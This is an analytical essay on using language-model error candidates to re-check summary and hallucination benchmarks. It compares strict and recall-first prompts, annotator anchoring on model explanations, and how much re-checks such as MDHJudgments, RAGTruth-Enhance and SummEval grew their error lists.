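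It is unclear how closely real models resemble this second case. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with their medical prompt, and its recall against the experts' labels stayed between 66% and 69%. They don't report how many distinct errors the nine runs found in total, which is the number that matters for a candidate pool. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) lists repeated sampling among the methods it did not test.

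### Comparisons on newer models

Code review provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of strict and loose prompts. Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's reviewers instructions that ranged from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing "as many findings as possible". They plot the results as a curve on which recall rises as precision falls, which the threshold model predicts. The comparison used real bugs and models from 2025. The paper gives no figures for the points on the curve, so the number of extra bugs per false alarm is unknown.

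They also found improvements that a threshold can't explain. GPT-5.1-Codex, a model for programming, had better recall and precision than GPT-5. GPT-5 itself caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the proposed change.

The trade-off is older than Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer. They name CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, as a forerunner, and McAleese and colleagues' finding about longer lists of criticisms came from CriticGPT.

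A prompt can shift the threshold for reporting errors without mentioning it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether short Python programs met their requirements. When it only had to give a verdict, it accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones. When it also had to explain the verdict, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected 451 correct ones. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each additional faulty program caught, close to the ratio in the example with 1,000 claims. The unfounded objections included unstated requirements and guesses about how the program would run. On FINAL, reasoning step by step made the models better at the task, whereas here the request for an explanation seems mostly to have lowered GPT-4o's threshold for rejecting a program.

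*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated this kind of experiment with six AI reviewers and also found fewer false alarms when the prompt asked only for a verdict. But the number of false alarms depended heavily on the labels. If 10% of the programs were faulty, 59% of the rejections under the fullest prompt would be false alarms according to the benchmarks' audited labels, but only 35% after further adjudication. Incomplete labels can therefore make a loose prompt look worse than it is. False alarms also make up a larger share of rejections when faulty programs are rarer, but that effect is real. If 30% of the programs were faulty, the two figures would be 27% and 12%.

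Recent advice for developers supports the same conclusion, although it rests on less evidence. jc-aiwiki, a third-party wiki, summarizes guidance for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. According to the wiki, the model may follow an old instruction to report only severe problems too closely and withhold others, so it recommends asking for every issue, "including uncertain and low-severity ones". CodeRabbit, which sells automated code reviews, offers a similar explanation for a drop from 35 to 29 critical findings when it tried Claude Opus 4.8. But the number of minor comments roughly doubled, which is hard to explain if the model was following an instruction to report only severe problems.

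This is good evidence that a looser prompt produces more reports, and reasonable evidence that some of the extra reports are real errors. It is less certain that there are enough extra errors to matter, because OpenAI published no figures for its curve and the hint on FINAL added almost nothing for three of the four models. The 31% increase in FINAL's listed errors doesn't settle this either, because the researchers never repeated that search with a stricter prompt.

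No published study seems to compare a recall-first prompt with a precision-oriented one on the same summaries, using a current model and having people check every report. FINAL's two prompts with examples would be a good starting point, since they differ in only a few lines. But the existing gold list couldn't serve as the answer key, because it already contains errors found with one of the two prompts. Annotators would have to check the reports from both prompts afresh, without knowing which prompt produced each one.

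## How people sort the candidates, and how far the model sways them

People decide which of the model's candidates enter the gold list, whatever prompt a project uses. For FINAL, an annotator compared each of GPT-4o's candidates with the article and marked the candidate as an error already on the list, a real error missing from the list, or not an error.

GPT-4o and the DeFacto workers described errors in different words, so annotators had to recognize when an error was already listed. For example, "the article names no country" and "the summary adds Peru" can describe the same error. An annotator who didn't notice this would have listed the error twice. A detector that reported it once would then have missed one of the two entries, because FINAL's judge matches each report to at most one entry.

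### Candidates that the annotators could not settle

Some candidates fit none of the three answers. One summary says the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the International Space Station, but the article says only that "the time came for his departure". The summary is right if he had already gone, but contains an error if he was still about to go. Another summary calls an accident "serious", while the article says only that the injured needed hospital treatment. Here the facts are clear, but readers can disagree about whether they make the accident serious.

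Peisakhovsky and colleagues removed the 181 summaries with candidates like these. This makes the benchmark cleaner, because no detector gains or loses points on a question that the annotators couldn't answer. It also makes the benchmark less representative of real summaries, which contain many phrases like "serious". A detector's score on FINAL is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles such phrases.

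The removal was also uneven. The annotators looked for doubtful phrases only where GPT-4o had flagged a candidate, so equally doubtful phrases that GPT-4o didn't flag remain in the benchmark as correct. The researchers also appear to have dropped about 24% of the summaries without a confirmed error, but only about 8% of those with at least one. The remaining error-free summaries are therefore probably easier than usual, and a detector that flags minor wording issues will raise fewer false alarms on them than elsewhere.

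A project could instead keep these summaries and put the doubtful candidates on a separate list. If a detector reported one of them, the report would count neither for nor against the detector. The summaries that also had confirmed errors could then have stayed in the benchmark.

In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at Duolingo, a language-learning company, labelled short sentences by what each reveals about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. They kept borderline cases and gave each a definite label. A senior expert reviewed some of the labels, and if a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's original label stood. The dataset therefore includes hard cases, but some of its labels could easily have been different.

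### Five kinds of false alarm

Peisakhovsky and colleagues don't describe the candidates they rejected in the recall-first run, but they did classify false alarms from their later tests of detectors on FINAL, using a random sample of 100 from each of the four models. They illustrate the five kinds they found with one short article and a summary of it that contains no errors. The article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, that the Hayabusa2 probe touched down and later returned samples to Earth, and that people hailed the mission as a major achievement. The summary calls Hayabusa2 a Japanese spacecraft and says that it landed on an asteroid, gathered samples and "has returned" them to Earth for research into the solar system.

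| Kind of false alarm | What the model objects to | Why the objection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The article never says that the samples returned to Earth | It does say so |
| Missed deduction | The article doesn't say that Hayabusa2 is Japanese | The "Japanese spacecraft" and the "Hayabusa2 probe" are clearly the same |
| Omission | The summary doesn't mention that the mission was a major achievement | A summary may leave things out |
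| Overly literal reading | The summary says "spacecraft" where the article says "probe" | Both words fit |
| Invented problem | "Has returned" implies that the landing was recent | The phrase can also describe distant events |

Missed deductions and omissions were the most common. The recall-first run probably had a different mix, because its prompt lacked the instruction to ignore omissions.

Some of these false alarms are much easier to reject than others. Annotators can reject an omission just by noticing that the candidate concerns something absent from the summary. They can reject an objection based on overlooked information once they find that information in the article. Missed deductions and overly literal readings are harder because annotators have to decide how much a summary may infer or rephrase, and FINAL's definition of an error doesn't specify how obvious an inference has to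 be.

Annotators could sort the Hadfield candidate differently depending on how they read it. An annotator who thinks that "the time came for his departure" implies that he left would call the candidate a missed deduction and reject it. The researchers found the sentence ambiguous and removed the summary. The objection to "has returned" is also debatable, since some readers would take the phrase to mean that the landing was recent.

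### What the agreement figures measure

Only one annotator handled each example in FINAL, so the results could depend on who that was. To check this, two annotators judged the candidates for 150 examples. Their agreement was 87.7%, with a kappa of 0.731, which the researchers call substantial.

The researchers calculated these figures after merging the two answers that accept a candidate, "already listed" and "new". The figures therefore measure how well the annotators agreed on whether a candidate was an error, but not on whether it was new. The annotators also couldn't mark a candidate as undecidable. If the researchers had already removed the summaries with undecidable candidates, the annotators were judging an easier set than the original.

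The two annotators gave different answers for about one candidate in eight. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong about 7% of the time, which would be good for such a fine-grained task.

The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because both annotators read the same descriptions from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o objects convincingly to a reasonable paraphrase and both annotators accept the objection, the check records an agreement. The figures therefore show that two people judge the same suggestions alike, but not that either would have reached the same judgement without them. Testing that would have required someone to judge the same phrases without seeing GPT-4o's descriptions.

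### Requiring every checker to agree

A project can also have several people check each candidate and keep only those they all accept. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in chatbot answers, follows this rule and lists 7,470 errors in 1,050 answers. For example, a story set in Indonesia treats the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits.

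Two native speakers and two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, first marked errors in each answer separately. Both native speakers then had to agree on an error for it to enter the benchmark. If one of them had found it, the other had to confirm it, and if a model had found it, both had to confirm it.

The effect of such a rule is easy to calculate if the checkers make mistakes independently. Suppose 100 of 200 candidates are real errors, and each checker accepts 90% of the real errors and 20% of the false alarms.

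| Rule | Real errors kept | False alarms kept | Share of kept candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Two checkers must both accept | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Either of two checkers may accept | 99 | 36 | 73% |

Requiring both to accept removes most of the remaining false alarms, but it also loses another nine real errors. The answers containing those errors stay in the benchmark, so a detector that reports the errors loses precision. *JuICE* describes its list as conservative and acknowledges that some subtle or debatable errors may be missing. This is a particular problem for cultural errors, because people from the same country can disagree about what sounds wrong. The annotators came mainly from university communities, so the rule mostly keeps errors that two people from those communities agree on.

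The rule is less effective if the same explanation misleads both checkers. If a false alarm that convinces one checker had a 50% chance of convincing the other, instead of 20%, two checkers would let through ten false alarms instead of four. This risk is greater for errors that the models found in *JuICE*, because both native speakers judged those after reading a model's explanation. When a native speaker found the error, at least one of the two had noticed it without help.

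### How strongly suggestions can change labels

Psychologists call a suggestion's influence on later judgements anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it in a preregistered text-labelling experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations.

The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions. For each excerpt, annotators chose all the labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each excerpt without help. Three other groups of five saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen. The first group saw a plain list, the second saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the labels already highlighted on the form. Each annotator took part in only one condition.

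The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who chose the label | Without seeing GPT-4's labels | After seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions roughly doubled the share of GPT-4's labels that won a majority. The note about AI made little difference, but highlighting the labels produced the most unanimous agreement, at 38%. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 also had a strong effect, with 65% of its labels winning a majority.

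These changes affected what the data appeared to show about the conversations. Unaided annotators applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. The changes also raised GPT-4's average F1 score, which was 0.47 against the unaided majority but 0.79 for the same labels against the majority of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

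Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect. The researchers included test questions with fairly clear answers, and annotators who saw suggestions failed them about as often as those who saw none. In most conditions, annotators who saw suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers, so asking people whether they were sure would not have revealed the problem.

The results matter for agreement checks like FINAL's. Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several annotators the same suggestions raises their agreement. High agreement is therefore good evidence of accurate labels only if there is another reason to think the suggestions are right.

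However, the effect should be weaker when people check errors in summaries. Deciding whether a speaker is expressing "Resilience, Connection, & Hope" takes interpretation, whereas readers can usually check in the article whether the police investigated Philips or Amazon. The annotators in that study were also crowdworkers, while FINAL's were the researchers themselves. Schroeder and colleagues say that experts might be less easily swayed, but they didn't test this. In FINAL, anchoring is most likely to matter for candidates that depend on interpretation, such as the "serious" accident. The researchers removed the cases they recognized as undecidable, but a persuasive explanation could still have made some doubtful cases look clear.

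### Medical experts and the comments they read

Cecil and Freedman asked medical experts to judge a section of a chatbot answer from their own knowledge, and recorded their judgements. The experts then read comments about possible errors and could change their minds, and their judgements were recorded again. GPT-5 wrote about half of the comments, and earlier annotators wrote the rest.

At first, the experts judged that there was an error 65% of the time, that there was none 22% of the time, and that they needed to do more research 12% of the time. After the comments, they changed a further 20% of all judgements to an error, with 12 percentage points coming from judgements that more research was needed and 8 from judgements of "no error". Most of the changes from "no error" concerned minor errors.

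The procedure encouraged this seemingly large effect. Only experts who had not already marked an error received the follow-up question, so it could add errors but not remove them. The question also told them to assume that the comments were correct, so they judged how serious the problem would be if the comment was right, rather than whether it was right. Almost everyone who had wanted more research then marked an error, leaving only two sections in that group without one.

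Even so, the experts left about two thirds of their initial "no error" judgements unchanged. Some of the comments concerned clarity or missing information, so an expert could accept them without thinking that the section contained a false statement.

The study also had fact-checkers judge the same 834 sections. They read the comments too, but then had to find a reliable source and decide what it showed. They initially wanted more research in 35% of their judgements. In about two thirds of those cases, they concluded that the evidence, or the lack of any, pointed to an error, and in nearly a quarter they found evidence that the section was correct.

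The medical experts, who did no research, almost never reached that second conclusion. Some of the additional errors they reported may therefore be false alarms that a search would have ruled out. The comparison isn't exact, because the fact-checkers had less medical knowledge and probably wanted to research some sections that an expert could have judged without research.

The overall results give less reason to worry about GPT-5's influence. Its reports had a precision of 90% by both the medical experts' decisions and the fact-checkers'. For the original human annotators, precision was 87% by the experts' decisions and 75% by the fact-checkers'. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the annotators' comments may have influenced the experts more than the fact-checkers, or that the experts recognized problems the fact-checkers couldn't. If the experts were deferring to comments, they don't seem to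 have deferred to GPT-5 in particular.

### Adjudicators who saw the models' reasons

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, gave the models more influence over the final labels. They rechecked two older benchmarks of news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C, which record only whether each summary contains an error. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason, and quoted any faulty words they found. Two of the researchers then adjudicated cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 such cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of the 242 in SummEval.

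The adjudicators worked separately at first, but each saw the original label and both models' reasons from the start. They followed their own understanding of what counts as an error. When both models' labels differed from the original, the final decision matched the models' label in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval.

Those averages don't show the difference between finding an error and finding none. We can calculate the number of cases in each group from the paper's percentages. The table combines the two benchmarks.

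| Who said that the summary had an error | Cases | Final decision: error |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, but not the original label | 44 | 43 |
| One model only | 34 | 29 |
| One model and the original label | 23 | 22 |
| The original label only | 40 | 13 |

The adjudicators agreed that the summary contained an error in 94 of the 101 cases where at least one model reported one, and in 13 of the 40 where only the original label indicated one. A model that reported an error quoted the words and explained what was wrong with them, while the original label came with no explanation. To confirm an error that both models had missed, the adjudicators had to find it themselves, just after reading two explanations of why the summary was fine.

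The models may have been right in most of these cases. SummEval's original labels are strict: a summary counts as faulty if any of three experts gave it less than full marks for consistency, so some of the 40 summaries may never have had a real error. But the experiment can't separate these explanations, since nobody judged the same summaries without seeing the models' answers. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that the models' reasons and quotations can influence adjudicators.

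The rule for settling disagreements gave the models a further advantage. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the researchers took a majority vote of five labels: one from each adjudicator, one from each model, and the original. In these cases, which were the hardest for the adjudicators, their votes cancelled out and had no effect on the result. The final label was the models' label if they agreed and the original label if they didn't.

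This rule can't have changed many labels. The adjudicators initially disagreed on only five cases in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval, and they settled an unknown number of those by discussion. The larger risk is that the models' explanations influenced both adjudicators before any vote.

### Correction and deference

A person who changes an answer after reading a model's explanation may be correcting a mistake, or may be accepting the model's claim without checking it properly. Both can happen in the same project, or even in a single judgement, when someone checks the source but settles any doubt in the model's favour.

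We can't tell from the number of accepted candidates which of these happened. Suppose 100 candidates include 60 real errors and 40 false alarms. A checker who sees only the suspicious phrases accepts 50 of the real errors and 4 of the false alarms. After reading the model's explanations, the checker accepts 56 real errors and 12 false alarms. The gold list has grown by 14 entries, but only six are real errors. In terms of signal detection theory, the checker has lowered the threshold for accepting a candidate. If the explanations had only helped the checker tell which candidates were right, the number of false alarms would have stayed the same or fallen.

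Testing for deference therefore requires some candidates that are known to be wrong, like the false errors that Riley and colleagues planted in translations. A few translators left many of these in place. In any benchmark where only one person checks each example, a lenient checker's examples will contain more false entries than everyone else's. FINAL had one person check each example, and the paper reports no test with planted errors.

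Saunders and colleagues found little sign of deference when readers used a model's criticisms of summaries, but these readers were looking for clear, deliberately planted flaws. Suggestions had a much larger effect on the interpretive labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments suggest that people can use a model's suggestions well when they can check them against something definite, and are easier to sway otherwise.

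### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Hiding the model's output until a person has made a first judgement can reduce anchoring. Gao and colleagues did this when they relabelled their sentences. They rechecked sentences where a model disagreed with the old labels, but the annotators judged those sentences before considering the model's output. The senior expert then looked at selected disagreements and changed a label only if there was clear evidence against it.

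The model could still influence the labels through the guidelines. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for patterns in labelled sentences, and language experts used its suggestions to write more detailed instructions. Under the new instructions, for example, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counts as evidence that the speaker is a vegetarian. Experts reviewed each change, but any mistake they missed would have affected every annotator in the same way, so checking agreement between annotators wouldn't have revealed it.

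Hiding the model's output from annotators is harder when their task is to filter candidates. In *WhoSaidIt*, an annotator can decide whether a sentence comes from a parent without knowing the model's answer. In FINAL, the candidate is itself the model's judgment, and annotators see it because people didn't notice the problem on their own. If annotators first had to search the whole summary without help, they would miss many of the same errors again.

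A compromise would be to show the words that GPT-4o flagged but hide its description of the mistake at first. For example, an annotator could see only "record number of sales" and answer whether the article supports it, then read GPT-4o's description and answer again. The annotator would still know where to look. The project could also highlight phrases that GPT-4o had not flagged, so that not every highlighted phrase seems suspicious.

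This procedure would also record how often the descriptions changed people's answers. GPT-4o's wording would have less influence on an annotator's judgment of an error they had already recognized from the phrase alone. If the annotator accepted an error only after reading the description, a second person could check it against the article. Some of these errors would be real, because the description might point out a contradiction that is easy to overlook.

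People who have just said that a phrase is correct may not want to change their answer. Schroeder and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to show the model's confidence or several alternative suggestions instead of a single set. For a candidate error, the alternative could be the best argument that the summary is right. In the Hadfield case, an annotator would then read both the argument that the article never says he left and the argument that "the time came for his departure" may mean he did.

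## How many additional errors other re-checked benchmarks gained

GPT-4o's candidates lengthened FINAL's list of errors by 31%. Other projects that re-checked existing labels report gains ranging from less than 10% to tenfold. These figures are hard to compare because some projects counted individual errors and others counted texts with at least one error.

Cecil and Freedman built MDHJudgments, a benchmark of medical chatbot answers, and applied the same procedure to part of MedExpert, an older dataset of the same kind. Blue Guardrails relabelled part of RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers written from retrieved documents, to make *ragtruth-plus-plus* (usually written RAGTruth++). Yu and colleagues also relabelled part of RAGTruth to make RAGTruth-Enhance, which they created to test their own detector. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for wrong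 labels in four datasets from TRUE, a collection of benchmarks on whether a text agrees with its source. Atasoy and colleagues did the same with QAGS-C and SummEval.

| Benchmark | Who proposed candidates | What the prompt favoured | Who checked them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDHJudgments | GPT-5 and human annotators | Precision | Medical experts and fact-checkers | Sections with a confirmed error roughly doubled |
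| MedExpert (part) | GPT-5 | Precision | Medical experts | 51 of 65 unlabelled candidates confirmed |
| RAGTruth++ | Unclear | Unclear | Two annotators | 10 times as many marked spans |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | A language model | Not stated | Two of the researchers | 1.68 times as many faulty answers |
| Four TRUE datasets | Four language models | Neither | Two of the researchers | 6–21% of labels wrong, in both directions |
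| QAGS-C and SummEval | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Neither | Two of the researchers | 8% and 12% more faulty summaries |

None of these projects reports using a recall-first prompt, so their results can't show how much such a prompt adds to a re-check.

### New errors and wider definitions

A re-check can lengthen a gold list by adding errors that the first annotators overlooked or things they weren't asked to look for. In the Philips summary, the word "record" is an overlooked error if the benchmark counts everything the source doesn't support. If the original instructions asked only for contradictions, the first annotators were right to leave "record" out, and adding it widens the definition of an error.

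A wider definition of an error may suit the benchmark's users better, but the entries it adds are not evidence that people miss errors, or that a model finds what people miss. A project could separate these entries from missed errors by asking checkers whether each candidate is an error under the original instructions as well as the new ones. None of the projects in the table reports how many candidates were errors under the original instructions, so we can only estimate how much of each gain came from the wider definition.

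### What GPT-5 added to several human readers

MDHJudgments contains 541 answers from three language models to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Some questions concern costs or finding a doctor. For 140 answers, Cecil and Freedman used a prompt designed to insert a factual error. They split each answer at its line breaks into sections, about eight per answer.

The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. Most answers had two to eight annotators, who first rated the whole answer and then marked the sections that contained an error. GPT-5 judged the same sections with its cautious prompt.

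The researchers sent 834 sections to adjudication. In 402 of these, the annotators disagreed with each other, and in 389 only GPT-5 had reported an error. Another 35 came from answers with a deliberately inserted error that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged. In the remaining eight, only the annotators had reported an error. Medical experts and a separate group of fact-checkers each judged all 834 sections.

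The table shows how often each group found an error. A section counts as half if two adjudicators from the same group disagreed about it.

| | Sections | Error, according to medical experts | Error, according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 had flagged the section | 592 | 530 (90%) | 514 (87%) |
| GPT-5 had not flagged it | 242 | 173 (71%) | 115 (48%) |
| Total | 834 | 703 (84%) | 629 (75%) |

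By the medical experts' decisions, GPT-5 raised the number of faulty sections found by at least 87%. The experts rejected 62 of the 592 sections it flagged. Even if all 62 were among the 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged, 327 of those would still contain an error. A project that adjudicated only the annotators' disagreements would have missed them and found at most 376 faulty sections instead of 703. By the fact-checkers' decisions, the increase was at least 98%.

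An individual annotator found only about 20% of the errors in the completed labels. GPT-5 found 71% of the errors as judged by the medical experts and 80% as judged by the fact-checkers. Several annotators together did much better than one, but still flagged at most about half of the sections the experts judged faulty.

Medical professionals marked fewer errors in the first pass than the students and AI researchers did, and had lower recall. This may be because the students and researchers were instructed to find at least one source for their judgements, while the professionals could rely on what they knew.

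GPT-5 also missed many errors that people caught. Most of the 242 sections it didn't flag were in the pool because at least one annotator had objected to them, and the medical experts found an error in 71% of the 242. If the researchers had replaced the annotators with GPT-5, they would have lost about a quarter of the sections the experts judged faulty, or 18% of those the fact-checkers judged faulty.

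GPT-5 achieved this gain with the cautious prompt, so much of the benefit of a re-check may come from adding a model, regardless of the prompt. With a recall-first prompt, GPT-5 might have found some of the errors it missed, but Cecil and Freedman didn't try one.

The completed labels are also uncertain. Medical experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 sections that two of them judged, and fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203. The adjudicators also read comments that could sway them. A more cautious count would include only the sections where both groups found an error, about 554 of the 834. Of the 592 sections GPT-5 flagged, 203 would have reached the adjudicators without it, so many of those 554 must have depended on it.

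### How much the definition changed in the medical datasets

The first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments worked under narrower instructions than the adjudicators. Their guidelines excluded reference checking and had no category for missing information. The adjudicators read comments that could point out problems with references or missing information, and the medical experts' instructions allowed a nonexistent publication to count as a minor inaccuracy.

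Among the sections that the medical experts judged faulty, 21% had a comment about citations, 22% had one about missing information and 40% had one about clarity. A section could have comments of several kinds, so these figures don't show how many sections counted as faulty only because of the wider definition. That definition probably explains some of the annotators' low recall, since they were scored against it but nobody had given it to them.

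The definition can't explain most of the gain, though. The medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their judgements before reading any comments. About half of the faulty sections had a comment about other medical information, and 15% had one about numbers. GPT-5 also didn't clearly widen the definition more than people did. It commented on citations less often than the annotators (16%, against 21–29% for the three groups of annotators), but on clarity more often (36%, against 24–29%).

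The definition matters more for MedExpert, which covers pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. Experts had marked the sentences that contained errors, focusing on possible harm to patients. Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 on these answers and gave medical experts 124 sections where its output differed from the existing label. GPT-5 had flagged an error in 65 sections that had no error label, and the experts agreed on 51 of them (78%).

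Cecil and Freedman then reread the 51 errors. Some seemed harmless, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which doctors take fluid from around the fetus. Others hardly seemed medical, such as how an answer about diet during pregnancy classified a cheese. MedExpert's annotators may have had good reason to leave these out. But one answer misdescribed how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, which could have led to harm, so the annotators seem to have missed a real error even under the original definition.

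The paper cautions that its definition of an error was broader than MedExpert's and that the result isn't an audit of MedExpert by MedExpert's own standard. It doesn't report how many of the 51 errors fell outside the original scope. The 78% is the share of GPT-5's candidates that passed checking in a selected subset, so it can't be used to estimate how much longer MedExpert's full list would become.

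### A tenfold and a threefold increase in RAGTruth

The largest reported gain is in RAGTruth++, which re-checked 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth and raised the number of marked faulty spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues describe the process as an independent review by two annotators and don't mention a model. The increase is therefore strong evidence that the original labels were incomplete, but not that model-proposed candidates are effective.

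For RAGTruth-Enhance, a language model judged all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test portion, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 (58%) where its judgement differed from the original annotation. They reviewed each case separately and then discussed their disagreements. They kept the original labels on the other answers after a random check of 70 found that more than 98% of the labels were right.

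The re-check found errors in 676 answers that had none marked before. The new labels include 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the old ones and 3.1 times as many faulty spans. If the reviewers cleared few of the answers previously marked faulty, the number of faulty answers rose from roughly 1,000 to 1,670, or from 37% of all answers to 62%.

RAGTruth++ and RAGTruth-Enhance ended up with similar numbers of marked spans per answer, although the count rose about tenfold in the first and threefold in the second. RAGTruth++ went from 0.2 spans per answer to 2.1. RAGTruth-Enhance added 3,540 spans, which implies a rise from about 0.6 per answer to a little under 2. The ratios differ mainly because the original annotators had marked so few spans in the 408 answers re-checked for RAGTruth++. The comparison is rough, since RAGTruth-Enhance also includes descriptions written from structured data.

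The number of spans can also grow without anyone finding a new error. If one annotator marks a whole sentence and another marks three phrases in it, the second list has three times as many spans. The number of faulty answers doesn't depend on how annotators divide the text, so the 1.68 is easier to interpret than the 3.1.

Yu and colleagues sorted the added spans by type, which gives some idea of how many depend on a strict definition.

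| Type of added span | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalization | 39% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer calls it a "common route" |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25% | The source has 95 passengers and 5 crew falling ill, and the answer has 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | The source discusses whether a fraternity could sue a magazine, and the answer treats the matter as settled |
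| Outside knowledge | 8% | The source names "Joe Doe", and the answer calls him "John Doe" |
| Other | 10% | |

The wrong number of passengers and the wrong name are errors under almost any definition, and errors of these two types make up about a third of the added spans. Generalizations and inferences make up more than half. Some of these are just as clearly wrong, such as a claim about the fraternity that reversed the source's reasoning. But whether others are errors, like the "common route", depends on how much an answer may infer. If the original annotators allowed more inference than the reviewers did, part of the increase comes from the reviewers judging the same text more strictly.

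The paper gives 1,546 both as the number of answers the model flagged for review and as the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the label of every flagged answer. Even a very good model would normally flag some correct labels among 1,546, so either one of the figures is wrong or the reviewers changed labels they should have kept. The description doesn't specify whether they could see the model's judgement.

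### Re-checks that remove errors too

MedExpert's re-check also covered 59 sections where the original annotators had marked an error and GPT-5 had found none. The medical experts confirmed 32 of these errors and rejected 27. Across all 124 disputed sections, the re-check added 51 faulty sections and removed 27. A project that only asks a model for new candidates would have left those 27 sections labeled as faulty.

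Results for wrong labels can hide this difference. Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of their four datasets and had four language models, including GPT-4, judge whether each text was consistent with its source. They ran every model with four prompts and averaged the results. Two of the researchers then relabelled the examples where the averaged judgement differed from the original label.

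| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39% | 17% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34% | 21% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 18% | 8% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 23% | 6% |

Some of these wrong labels mark consistent text as inconsistent, so correcting them removes errors from the benchmark instead of adding hidden ones. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text says that she is the nominee in 2016, but the original label is "inconsistent". In MNBM, 27 labels were wrong, but only about 17 of the 160 summaries had been labeled "consistent". So at least about ten of the corrections must have changed a label from "inconsistent" to "consistent".

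Nahum and colleagues hid both the original label and the models' answers from the two people who relabelled the examples. The final decision matched the models in 84 of 182 disagreements, or 46%. In the re-check by Atasoy and colleagues, adjudicators saw the models' reasons. When both models opposed the original label, these adjudicators sided with them much more than 46% of the time. Those models were newer and the datasets were different, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how much the reasons swayed people. But the 46% is easier to trust as a sign of how often the models were right.

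Disputed labels were more often wrong when the models were more confident, and more than two thirds were wrong when the averaged confidence exceeded 95%. A project could therefore review only the most confident disagreements to save effort, or review all of them to find more errors. Nahum and colleagues reviewed all of them, which favoured recall even though their prompts asked only for a verdict.

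In QAGS-C, Atasoy and colleagues' re-check changed 16 summaries from error-free to faulty and six from faulty to error-free. This raised the number of faulty summaries by 8%, from 122 to 132. In SummEval, 56 summaries became faulty and 22 became error-free, which raised the total by 12%, from 294 to 328. But the researchers reviewed less than half of SummEval's disagreements. If the rest followed the same pattern, the total would be about 376, which is 28% above the original 294.

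Even these gains measure something different from FINAL's. The prompt asked each model to quote only the first error it found, and the final labels record only whether a summary has any error. The re-check could therefore add newly found faulty summaries, but not further errors in summaries already known to be faulty. Much of FINAL's gain came from such further errors.

Using a different checker also affects the results. Riley and colleagues found that translators changed other people's annotations more than their own, and automatic annotations most of all. So when new people re-check annotations, some changes will reflect differences between annotators, even if no model is involved.

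### An early experiment with model criticisms

The 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues comes closer to a recall-first search than most of the later projects, although it did not re-check a benchmark. The researchers trained a language model to criticize summaries and made it produce a criticism even of perfect ones. They collected eight criticisms of each summary at varying levels of randomness and removed the duplicates. People who saw the criticisms listed about 50% more problems than people who worked alone. They also criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for unaided readers.

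Most of the additional problems were minor. The model's criticisms were also mainly about things the summaries left out, which FINAL would not count as errors. Reports of inaccuracies increased only modestly, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to how many factual errors a similar search would add to a benchmark.

In the same experiment, the assisted readers saw the model's criticisms before they had searched for themselves. They adopted about as many of these as unaided readers found on their own, but their total was only about 50% higher, so they must have written only about half as many criticisms of their own as the unaided readers did. They would probably have written some of the adopted criticisms anyway, but adopting others may have replaced a search that would have found something different. A project that wants both the errors people find and the errors the model finds should have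 people finish their own search before they see the model's candidates, as the annotators in MDHJudgments did.

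## What the filtering costs in annotator effort

People who filter a model's candidates spend time on false alarms as well as on real errors. If one check takes *t* minutes and a share *p* of the candidates are real errors, confirming one real error takes 1/*p* checks, or *t*/*p* minutes, on average. At two minutes per check, that is 4 minutes if half of the candidates are real errors and 20 minutes if a tenth are.

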